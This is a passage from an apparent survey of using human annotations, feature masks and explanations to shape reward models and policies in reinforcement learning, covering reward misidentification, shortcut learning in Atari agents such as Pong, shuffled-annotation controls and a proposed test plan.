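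Karalus tested the method on Walker, HalfCheetah and Hopper, three simulated robots that learn to move, with 700 comparisons of clips up to 50 steps long. A program acted as the annotator and chose between clips by their true rewards. It made its marks by applying Integrated Gradients, a saliency method, to a policy that had already learned the task. The marks therefore show which steps a trained network was sensitive to, and these may differ from the reasons a person would give. The robots also receive a true reward for their movement at every step, so these tasks hardly test how well the method assigns credit when rewards are delayed.

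Over ten runs per condition, average scores during training were higher with marks on all three robots, but only the Hopper result was conclusive, because the confidence intervals overlapped for Walker and HalfCheetah. Both methods eventually reached the same scores, so the benefit is faster learning. The advantage persisted in several tests where the simulated annotator made human-like errors, such as choosing the wrong clip. Karalus tuned the shared settings for the method without marks, which makes the comparison stricter. But no run used the sparsity term alone, so it is uncertain how much the marks themselves contributed.

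### Reasons in words

*PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) lets people explain a choice in a sentence, and changes the predicted reward instead of the reward's saliency. In the main example, a robot moves along a corridor among people. A large language model receives the explanation and a list of features: distance to the goal, distance to humans and speed. For each feature the person mentioned, it outputs whether the person approved and whether the value was high or low. From "was less close to hitting a human/wall and moved at a slower pace", it extracts approval of a high distance to humans and of a low speed.

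The program then searches the preferred clip for the stretch of fixed length where the feature was highest or lowest, and marks it as a positive highlight $h^+$ or a negative one $h^-$. The reward model trains on

$$
L_{\text{pref}}-\alpha_+\sum_{l}\lambda^l\,\hat r(h^+_l)+\alpha_-\sum_{l}\lambda^l\,\hat r(h^-_l)
$$

where $h_l$ is the step *l* places before the end of the highlight and $\lambda$ reduces the weight of earlier steps. The printed formulas have the last two signs the other way round, which would lower the reward for behaviour that people praised, but the text makes the aim clear.

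Unlike a comparison, this loss can represent the judgment of a person who prefers a clip overall but objects that the robot came too close to a group of people. The preference loss raises the predicted reward at every step of that clip, including the steps near the group, while the negative highlight lowers the reward there. The added terms don't set how far to raise or lower a reward, so the result depends on the weights and on any limits built into the network's output. The search can also pick the wrong moment. If someone says that the robot was too fast, the program marks the fastest stretch, even if the person meant a slower one beside a child.

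*Uni-RLHF* offers another format for marking steps. Annotators pick out key moments in a clip, such as taking a key or opening a door, and *Uni-RLHF* describes training a predictor on these moments to point the agent to similar states. The marks guide the agent through this predictor rather than through a reward model's saliency.

### Marking features of a state

People can also say which features of a state decided their choice. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) assumes that any feature a person doesn't mention was irrelevant to that choice. Their method swaps the values of unmentioned features between the two options and keeps the person's answer as the label. This applies Teso and Kersting's strategy of altered copies to pairs.

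Suppose a person prefers a mushroom with the features (0, 1) to one with (10, 2), and names only the first feature, its poison content. The program adds a second pair, (0, 2) and (10, 1), with the first mushroom again preferred. If the reward is $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$, the two preference losses add up to

$$
\log\big(1+e^{10\theta_1+\theta_2}\big)+\log\big(1+e^{10\theta_1-\theta_2}\big)
$$

Changing the sign of $\theta_2$ leaves this sum unchanged, and the sum is lowest at $\theta_2=0$ for any value of $\theta_1$. The swapped pair therefore trains the model to ignore the second feature without any saliency term. The number of extra pairs grows quickly with the number of unmentioned features. A mushroom in the experiments has six features, so an answer that mentions only one yields up to 31 extra pairs, and one that mentions all six yields none.

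Peng and colleagues also asked which mushroom was better on each feature separately. In simulations, combining swaps with feature questions produced an accurate reward with the fewest comparisons, and plain comparisons did worst. The combined method's lead was largest when few features mattered. It also beat plain comparisons in a flight-booking task, where the language model GPT-4 identified the relevant features from descriptions that people had written.

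In a further study, 36 people answered 30 mushroom questions each, and the ranking of the methods was similar. Explaining choices in words didn't take people significantly longer than plain comparisons, but 12 people per method were too few to reliably detect a moderate difference. The participants followed reward rules the researchers gave them, so the study doesn't show how well people can explain their own preferences. Each task was a single choice from a list, with a linear reward and no later consequences.

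Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, used feature masks to learn rewards for a robot arm that hands over a coffee mug. The method belongs to inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain recorded demonstrations. Each demonstration comes with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", and GPT-4o, another language model, decides which of the 19 numbers describing the state matter for it. With $m_j=1$ for a relevant number, training adds an invariance loss:

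$$
\lambda\,\mathbb E\sum_{s}\sum_{j}(1-m_j)\,\big|\hat r(s^{(j)})-\hat r(s)\big|
$$

Here $s^{(j)}$ is the state *s* with random noise between 0 and 1 added to its *j*-th number. A human provides the demonstration and the instruction, and the language model interprets them to produce the mask.

The researchers scored each reward model by how often it picked the better of two new trajectories. A model that received the instruction but no mask needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to reach a similar score. Setting the irrelevant numbers to zero worked well with perfect masks but poorly with masks from GPT-4o. Mistakes in the mask did less harm with the invariance loss, which fits Ross and colleagues' case for discouraging a model from using a feature instead of deleting the feature.

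Vague instructions produced worse masks. When the instruction was clear, 79% of the numbers GPT-4o marked as relevant were correct, compared with 53% when the instruction was only "Stay away" or "Table". Hwang and colleagues therefore had a second language model compare the demonstration with the shortest path and guess what the person meant. Its list of guesses included the right instruction 76% of the time, and the share of correct marks rose to 71%.

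Gaze can supervise a reward model too. Saran and colleagues added their gaze loss to T-REX, which applies the Bradley–Terry loss to pairs from a ranked set of recorded games. They report an average improvement of 390% over T-REX without gaze across 20 Atari games. Low starting scores may have inflated this figure, as with their result for cloning. Like boxes, gaze marks places within a frame, so it doesn't show which moment in a recording accounts for its rank.

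### States that the reward model has not seen

Training pushes a policy toward the states that its reward model scores highest, and these may be unlike anything in the clips that people compared. A digit classifier isn't normally used to search for the pictures on which it is most confident.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured how much damage this can do. They trained reward models for three simulated robots on 52,326 comparisons each, which a program had labelled using the true reward. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one:

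| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (move an arm to a target) | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding (bring a spoon to a mouth) | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Each policy had found behaviour that its reward model scored highly, so the learning algorithm was not at fault. In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun very fast. The learned reward for this was 45.0, compared with 3.4 for the policy trained on the true reward. High speed and high reward were weakly correlated in the training clips, and the reward model had learned this correlation.

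A small error in the reward can grow in this way. Suppose the predicted reward per step is −*d* + 0.01*v*, where *d* is the distance to the target and *v* is the arm's speed. If *d* varies between 0 and 1 in the clips and *v* never exceeds 10, speed adds at most 0.1, and the model ranks most pairs correctly. But an arm that stays at distance 1 and spins at a speed of 200 gets −1 + 2 = 1 per step, while an arm that rests on the target gets 0.

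A mask that marks speed as irrelevant addresses this fault. When Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant features from the reward model's input, performance in Reacher improved greatly, and almost in proportion to the number removed. They suggest asking people, where possible, which features are irrelevant.

In Feeding, removing irrelevant features didn't help. Most training clips showed the spoon approaching from in front of the face, and the reward model learned that a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth was better. The difference becomes negative behind the head, so the model gave a higher reward to a spoon there than to one at the mouth. Any sensible annotator would mark the spoon's position relative to the mouth as relevant. The model had learned the wrong relation between that feature and the reward, and a mask can't correct that. A mask also can't supply a feature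 that is missing from the input. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and only 4% of its attempts succeeded.

Even when the mask is correct, training enforces it only near the recorded states, a weakness Heo and colleagues also found in classifiers. A neural network could ignore speed between 0 and 10, where a gradient penalty applies, but reward it at 50. This harms a classifier only if a test image happens to fall in such a gap, whereas optimizing a policy steers it toward any gap where the learned reward is high. The noise in Hwang and colleagues' invariance loss also reaches only one unit beyond the recorded states. Their robot evaluation picked the highest-scoring trajectory from a fixed set, so it did not test whether an optimized policy would go beyond that range.

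Tien and colleagues added a penalty for leaving the range of the training data. The penalty depended on another trained network, and performance became even worse because the agent learned to exploit the penalty as well.

A more direct remedy is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Karalus' method allows this, but the listed settings set both the total budget and the batch size at 700 comparisons. If both figures are right, the first batch used up the budget, and the agent trained for most of its 2 million steps without any new marks. Later comparisons could be very informative even without an explanation. If a person compared Reacher's spinning arm with a successful reach and chose the reach, the gap of 41.6 between the learned rewards would produce a preference loss of about 42, compared with 0.91 in the key example. Marking the arm's speed would also show why the person chose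 the reach. One comparison can't show this, because the clips also differ in whether the arm is folded and how far it is from the target.

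## Testing whether an agent acts for the annotated reasons

Most of the studies described so far evaluated agents by their return, by how much their saliency maps overlapped with the annotations, or by both. An agent can do well on both measures and still act for the wrong reason. In Pong, a standard network can comfortably beat the computer opponent while its saliency map highlights the ball and both paddles. The same network can then fail to hit the ball once the opponent's paddle is invisible. Ordinary play doesn't reveal this weakness, so an experimenter has to change the game to find out what an agent relies on.

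### Changing the game behind the picture

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed how researchers had interpreted the saliency maps of game-playing agents. They found 46 claims in 11 papers, and only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence. One untested claim was that an agent playing Seaquest had noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy, and it is hard to think of an experiment that could refute this. One of the tested claims was that an agent had memorised its routes in Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers who made this claim put an extra pellet next to a path the agent had taken in training, and the agent went past without eating it.

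Atrey and colleagues ran their own tests in Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets an experimenter change the state of the game before the program draws the screen. Many saliency methods change the pixels instead, for example by blurring a patch, which can produce pictures that never occur in the game. A network's response to such a picture may have little to do with how it plays. Changing the game state avoids this problem but can still affect more than the experimenter intended. Moving the player's character, for example, also changes its distance from every enemy.

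One of the claims they tested concerned Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. A trained agent's saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. Amidar is deterministic, so an agent that repeats its route sees the same score at the same point each time. It could therefore have learned to use the score to decide where to go next.

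To test this, Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways. They held it at one value, counted it down from 3,000, reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, or replaced it with a random number at similar intervals. All four changes reduced the agent's reward over the first 1,000 steps by varying amounts, usually because the agent died early. The displayed score therefore influenced how the agent played, although a player doesn't need to look at it.

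However, the saliency of the score changed over time in nearly the same way whichever change they made. Across the four changes, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was at most 0.27, so changes in saliency account for less than 8% of the variation in changes in reward. Atrey and colleagues call all but one of these correlations insignificant, although their appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. With so many time steps, even a weak correlation can be statistically significant. The saliency map correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, but it was almost no help in predicting how much a change to the score would reduce the reward.

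Another claim came from Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Agents often dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, which lets the ball bounce around behind it. Saliency maps strongly highlight the finished tunnel, and several researchers, including Nikulin and colleagues, took this as a sign that agents treat it as a target. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the bricks sideways, which moves the tunnel but keeps it intact. Saliency on the tunnel weakened when they shifted it to the left and strengthened when they shifted it to the right. The original pattern also changed when they reflected the whole scene, including the ball and paddle. The agent's response depended on where the tunnel was, so it had not learned a general concept of a tunnel.

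This experiment measured saliency, not where the agent sent the ball. The Amidar results show that saliency does not always match behavior, so the agent might aim at the moved tunnel even though its saliency is lower there. Counting how often the ball goes through the moved tunnel would test more directly whether the agent aims at it.

From watching the saliency maps, Atrey and colleagues also had the impression that enemies in Amidar became more salient as they approached the player. But when the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlation between distance and saliency was close to zero for all five enemies.

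The same caution applies to agents trained on annotation masks. Training with CAMAL moved agents' saliency onto the monsters in ViZDoom, but Hundal and colleagues did not run the pixel-removal test on the agents or change the game to see whether the agents' actions depended on the monsters.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found the shortcut in Pong using an agent whose decisions people can read. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* introduces these agents, called SCoBots, which have several concept bottlenecks in a row. A concept bottleneck is a stage in a model that passes only named, understandable quantities to the next stage. The first describes each object on the screen by properties such as its type and position. The next computes relations between objects, including distances and speeds. A small network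 then learns from rewards to choose an action from these numbers. After training, a program converts the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no comparisons. In a skiing game, for example, one tree steered right when the skier's horizontal distance from the left flag was more than 15 pixels.

In Pong, the tree based its choice on the vertical distance between the two paddles and at least partly ignored the ball. Delfosse and colleagues found that the game moves the opponent's paddle toward the ball's height, so the paddle follows the ball with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable cue.

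Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent's paddle while the opponent kept playing, to check whether ordinary networks had learned the same shortcut. A convolutional network trained with PPO had averaged 16.4 in ordinary Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21 and a human reference score is 14.6. With the opponent hidden, its performance fell to the level of random play, which loses the ordinary game by about 20.7 points. The SCoBot and a deep Q-learning agent failed in the same way.

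The networks' saliency maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks like a sensible basis for playing. Guan and colleagues' annotation program marked the same three objects in Pong when they tested EXPAND, so a network that uses the shortcut could match those marks very well. A good player can look at the opponent's paddle to decide where to send the ball, but should not use it to work out where the ball is. A mask over regions of the screen can't distinguish between these two uses, because both depend on the same pixels.

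A SCoBot allows a more precise correction. A person can remove an object, a property or a single relation from the agent's inputs, then train the agent without it. Removing only the vertical distance between the paddles would leave the opponent's position available for aiming. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent altogether. The corrected agent scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, about the same as the 17.2 scored by the uncorrected agent, which relied on the shortcut. The corrected agent could also play when the opponent was hidden.

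Hiding the opponent's paddle doesn't affect the corrected agent, because its input never includes the opponent. Its success shows that an agent can play Pong well without seeing the opponent, but it doesn't test how the agent copes with unfamiliar input. Delfosse and colleagues also gave the agent correct descriptions of the objects, so it never had to find them in the image. An ordinary network has no separate input for the opponent that a person could delete.

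Another correction is to change the reward. Delfosse and colleagues gave a SCoBot extra reward for keeping its paddle level with the ball, and report that agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent. The bonus also helped with sparse reward. An untrained agent that moves at random wins its first point after about 2,200 steps on average, and the bonus reduced this to about 820. Such bonuses need careful design, however. In the skiing game, an agent rewarded for approaching the flags learned to stop between them, so the researchers had to add a second bonus for speed.

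*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* had already claimed in 2017, based on saliency maps, that Pong agents depended too much on their opponent. Atrey and colleagues list this among the claims that were not supported by an experiment. The 2017 maps showed an agent attending to little except its own paddle, whereas those collected by Delfosse and colleagues highlighted the ball and both paddles. Neither set of maps could establish what the agent was using the opponent for.

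### Simplified games

A network trained on ordinary Pong has never seen a frame with only one paddle, so it might fail the hidden-opponent test because the picture is unfamiliar rather than because it needs the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, created a version of Pong that separates these explanations better. They change values in the game's memory so that the opponent stands still after returning the ball, until the agent hits it back. Both paddles stay visible, but the opponent's position no longer shows where the ball is.

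PPO agents trained on the ordinary game scored 16.0 there and −12.6 against the motionless opponent. Agents trained on the altered game scored 18.1, so it is no harder to win. The *HackAtari* paper reports the same comparison for several other games, along with scores from a small number of people who had practised only the ordinary version:

| Game and change | PPO, ordinary game | PPO, altered game | PPO trained on altered game | People, ordinary game | People, altered game |
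|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway, cars all one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Boxing, only one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

In Pong, the agents and the people scored about the same against the motionless opponent. But the agents' score fell by almost 29 points when the game changed, while the people's did not fall, which is evidence that the agents relied on a shortcut. In Boxing, the people also did worse after the change, so it doesn't count as a simplification.

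Kangaroo shows how misleading a return can be. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to her captive joey, but she also earns points for punching monkeys. In the ordinary game, the agents scored 1,838, not far below the people's 2,344. Without the monkeys and coconuts, the people could reach the joey safely and scored 12,200, while the agents scored 0 because they had never learned to climb to the joey. Agents trained on the altered game also scored 0, so a misleading cue can't explain the drop. The change removed a source of points, and the agents did not find another through random play.

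In a larger study a year later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents trained with several learning algorithms on altered versions of 17 Atari games. One change moved the shields in Space Invaders by one or three pixels, which people often don't notice. Another kept all the cars in Freeway still, which makes crossing the road trivial. To allow for changes in difficulty, they subtracted a random player's score on each version from the agent's score before comparing the original and altered games.

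Performance fell significantly for every type of agent. SCoBots had the smallest drop, at 20%, which suggests that named objects reduce the drop but don't eliminate it. IMPALA, an agent with a larger network, still scored higher on average than expert humans on the altered games. Changing the network or the form of its input made more difference than changing the learning algorithm.

Blüml and colleagues also recruited 128 people online to play 15 of the games, and report that people adapted far better than the agents. Each person practised the ordinary game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. Because the altered version always came last, extra practice may have raised its scores. The comparison still shows whether a change makes a game too hard for people, which is its main purpose here.

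These tests are better at showing that an agent depends on something than at showing what it depends on. Keeping the opponent motionless breaks one relation between two objects, so a drop in score points fairly clearly to that relation. But a new maze in Ms. Pac-Man changes nearly every position on the screen, and an agent could fail there because it memorised a route or because it can't recognise a corridor in a new place. Since an annotation concerns particular objects, testing it requires a change that affects those objects and little else.

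### Shuffled annotations

An agent trained on masks may do better in an altered game for reasons other than the masks' content. An extra loss term constrains a network much as a penalty on large weights does, and some constraint can help whatever the target. In Hundal and colleagues' classifier experiments, a rival method was about as accurate as CAMAL even though its saliency hardly overlapped with the objects. Using alternative gaze targets, as Pani and colleagues did, is one way to check whether the target's content matters.

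A stricter control is to shuffle the annotations, so that each image gets one made for another image, and then train as usual. The shuffled annotations have the same sizes, shapes and typical positions as the real ones, but no longer correspond to what is in the image. If they help as much as the real ones, the benefit doesn't depend on matching each annotation to its image.

Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, used this control with a vision transformer that classifies photographs. The human data came from SALICON, a collection of 15,000 photographs with records of where people looked, estimated from their mouse movements or clicks. Training changed only the attention layers, which hold about a third of the model's weights. One loss term pulled the model's attention map towards the human map, and another kept the model's final summary of each image close to the original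 model's.

The model trained on real fixations matched human attention better than both the original model and the shuffled control on all five measures that Knights used. He also compared how densely the models attended to different kinds of object. In this table, a positive number means more attention to people and animals than to inanimate things, or to small objects than to large ones:

| Preference | Original model | Shuffled fixations | Real fixations | People |
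|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and animals | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.077 |
| Small objects | −0.007 | 0.000 | 0.009 | 0.030 |

Half of the increased preference for people and animals, and about two fifths of the shift towards small objects, also appeared with shuffled fixations. One likely reason is that people tend to look near the centre of a photograph whatever it shows, and shuffling preserves this tendency. Without the shuffled control, a researcher would have attributed the whole change to the match between the fixations and the pictures.

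The match affected the attention maps but barely changed classification accuracy on ordinary photographs, distorted ones or objects in unusual positions. Knights presents this as alignment that does not reduce performance. The result was likely because the part of the model that turns the summary into a class stayed fixed and the loss discouraged any change in the summary. A model can therefore acquire a more human-looking attention map while giving much the same answers as before, so such maps should be used cautiously as evidence of better reasons.

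The evidence also comes from only one model, trained once in each condition. The statistical tests compare thousands of images, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs. When Knights applied a similar procedure to ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the match with human attention got worse and accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%. He suggests that convolutional networks lack a separate attention mechanism that training could adjust. But CAMAL greatly improved the overlap on a smaller network of the same family, so the particular loss and settings may be the cause.

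### A test plan for Pong

An experiment on Pong could combine these controls to test whether human-drawn boxes around the ball and the agent's own paddle can stop a network that sees only the screen from relying on the opponent's paddle. Annotators would need a precise instruction, such as to box whatever the agent needs to see to hit the ball. If they were asked only what matters in the game, many would also box the opponent's paddle, and their boxes would then allow the network to keep relying on it.

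The agents could learn with EXPAND, but its blurred copies would still show roughly how high the opponent's paddle is. The program should instead fill the area outside the boxes with the background colour, which removes the paddle.

Three groups of agents would differ only in their feedback:

1. The first group gets labels without boxes.
2. The second gets labels with boxes in the right places.
3. The third gets labels with boxes that the program has shuffled between frames after the annotator has finished.

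Annotators should not know which group an agent belongs to. Every agent should receive the same amount of annotation time rather than the same number of labels. If drawing boxes slowed annotators as much as it did in Guan and colleagues' Enduro trial, the group without boxes would get about 19% more labels, and the boxes would justify the effort only if they helped more than those extra labels.

The version with the motionless opponent should be used only for the final test, not for training or choosing settings. Choosing the loss weight by the score in ordinary Pong would favour agents that use the shortcut, the same problem that Ross and colleagues described for validation data. The score in the version with the hidden opponent could be used instead, with the same number of settings tried for each group. That version would make a poor final test because it looks almost exactly like the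 altered copies used in training. The motionless opponent is a harder test because its paddle is fully visible and gives the wrong information.

Each group needs several training runs because runs differ by chance. Suppose the average scores of different runs against the motionless opponent have a standard deviation of 4 points, which is in line with the margins of 2.4 to 4.4 in the *HackAtari* results for Pong. The standard error of the difference between two groups of *n* runs is then $4\sqrt{2/n}$. An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8 standard errors, which is about 9 points with three runs per group and 5 points with ten. Playing more games with the same trained network makes its average more precise but doesn't replace additional runs.

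Each network would then play, say, 30 complete games of each version. A test that needs less computation would delete the opponent's paddle from recorded frames and count how often the chosen action changes, but the count is hard to interpret. Suppose the action changes in 5% of frames and a point lasts 60 steps, which makes three changed actions per point. The agent has time to correct its position if those changes come while the ball is far away, but it may lose every point if they come just before the ball arrives. A changed action also alters where the paddle is and how the ball comes back, so the agent soon faces frames that are not in the recording. Complete games include both the lost points and these new frames.

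The program should also record where the agent's paddle is each time the ball reaches the agent's side. If the agent misses the ball but its paddle is level with the motionless opponent's, it is probably still following the opponent. If its paddle is level with neither the ball nor the opponent's paddle, the agent may be failing because the situation is new.

Suppose the average scores came out like this:

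| Feedback | Ordinary Pong | Motionless opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 16 | −12 |
| Labels with shuffled boxes | 15 | −6 |
| Labels with correct boxes | 16 | 8 |

Agents trained with correct boxes, shuffled boxes, or labels alone would score about the same in ordinary Pong. Against the motionless opponent, the agent trained with correct boxes would score 20 points more than the one trained with labels alone. Shuffled boxes would add only 6 points over labels alone, so the other 14 would depend on having the boxes in the right places.

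Shuffled boxes could also do harm, because they would often miss the ball and so train the network to ignore it. If the group trained on shuffled boxes scored −18, the gap between correct and shuffled boxes would grow to 26 points, but the correct boxes would be no more useful than before. Comparing correct boxes with labels alone shows whether drawing boxes is worth the annotators' time.

A researcher could use the same runs to check whether saliency maps can substitute for such tests. For each of the ten agents trained with correct boxes, they could measure the share of saliency that falls inside the boxes on new frames and compare it with the agent's score against the motionless opponent. If agents with high overlap scored no better than the rest, the researcher could not use overlap to choose between agents.
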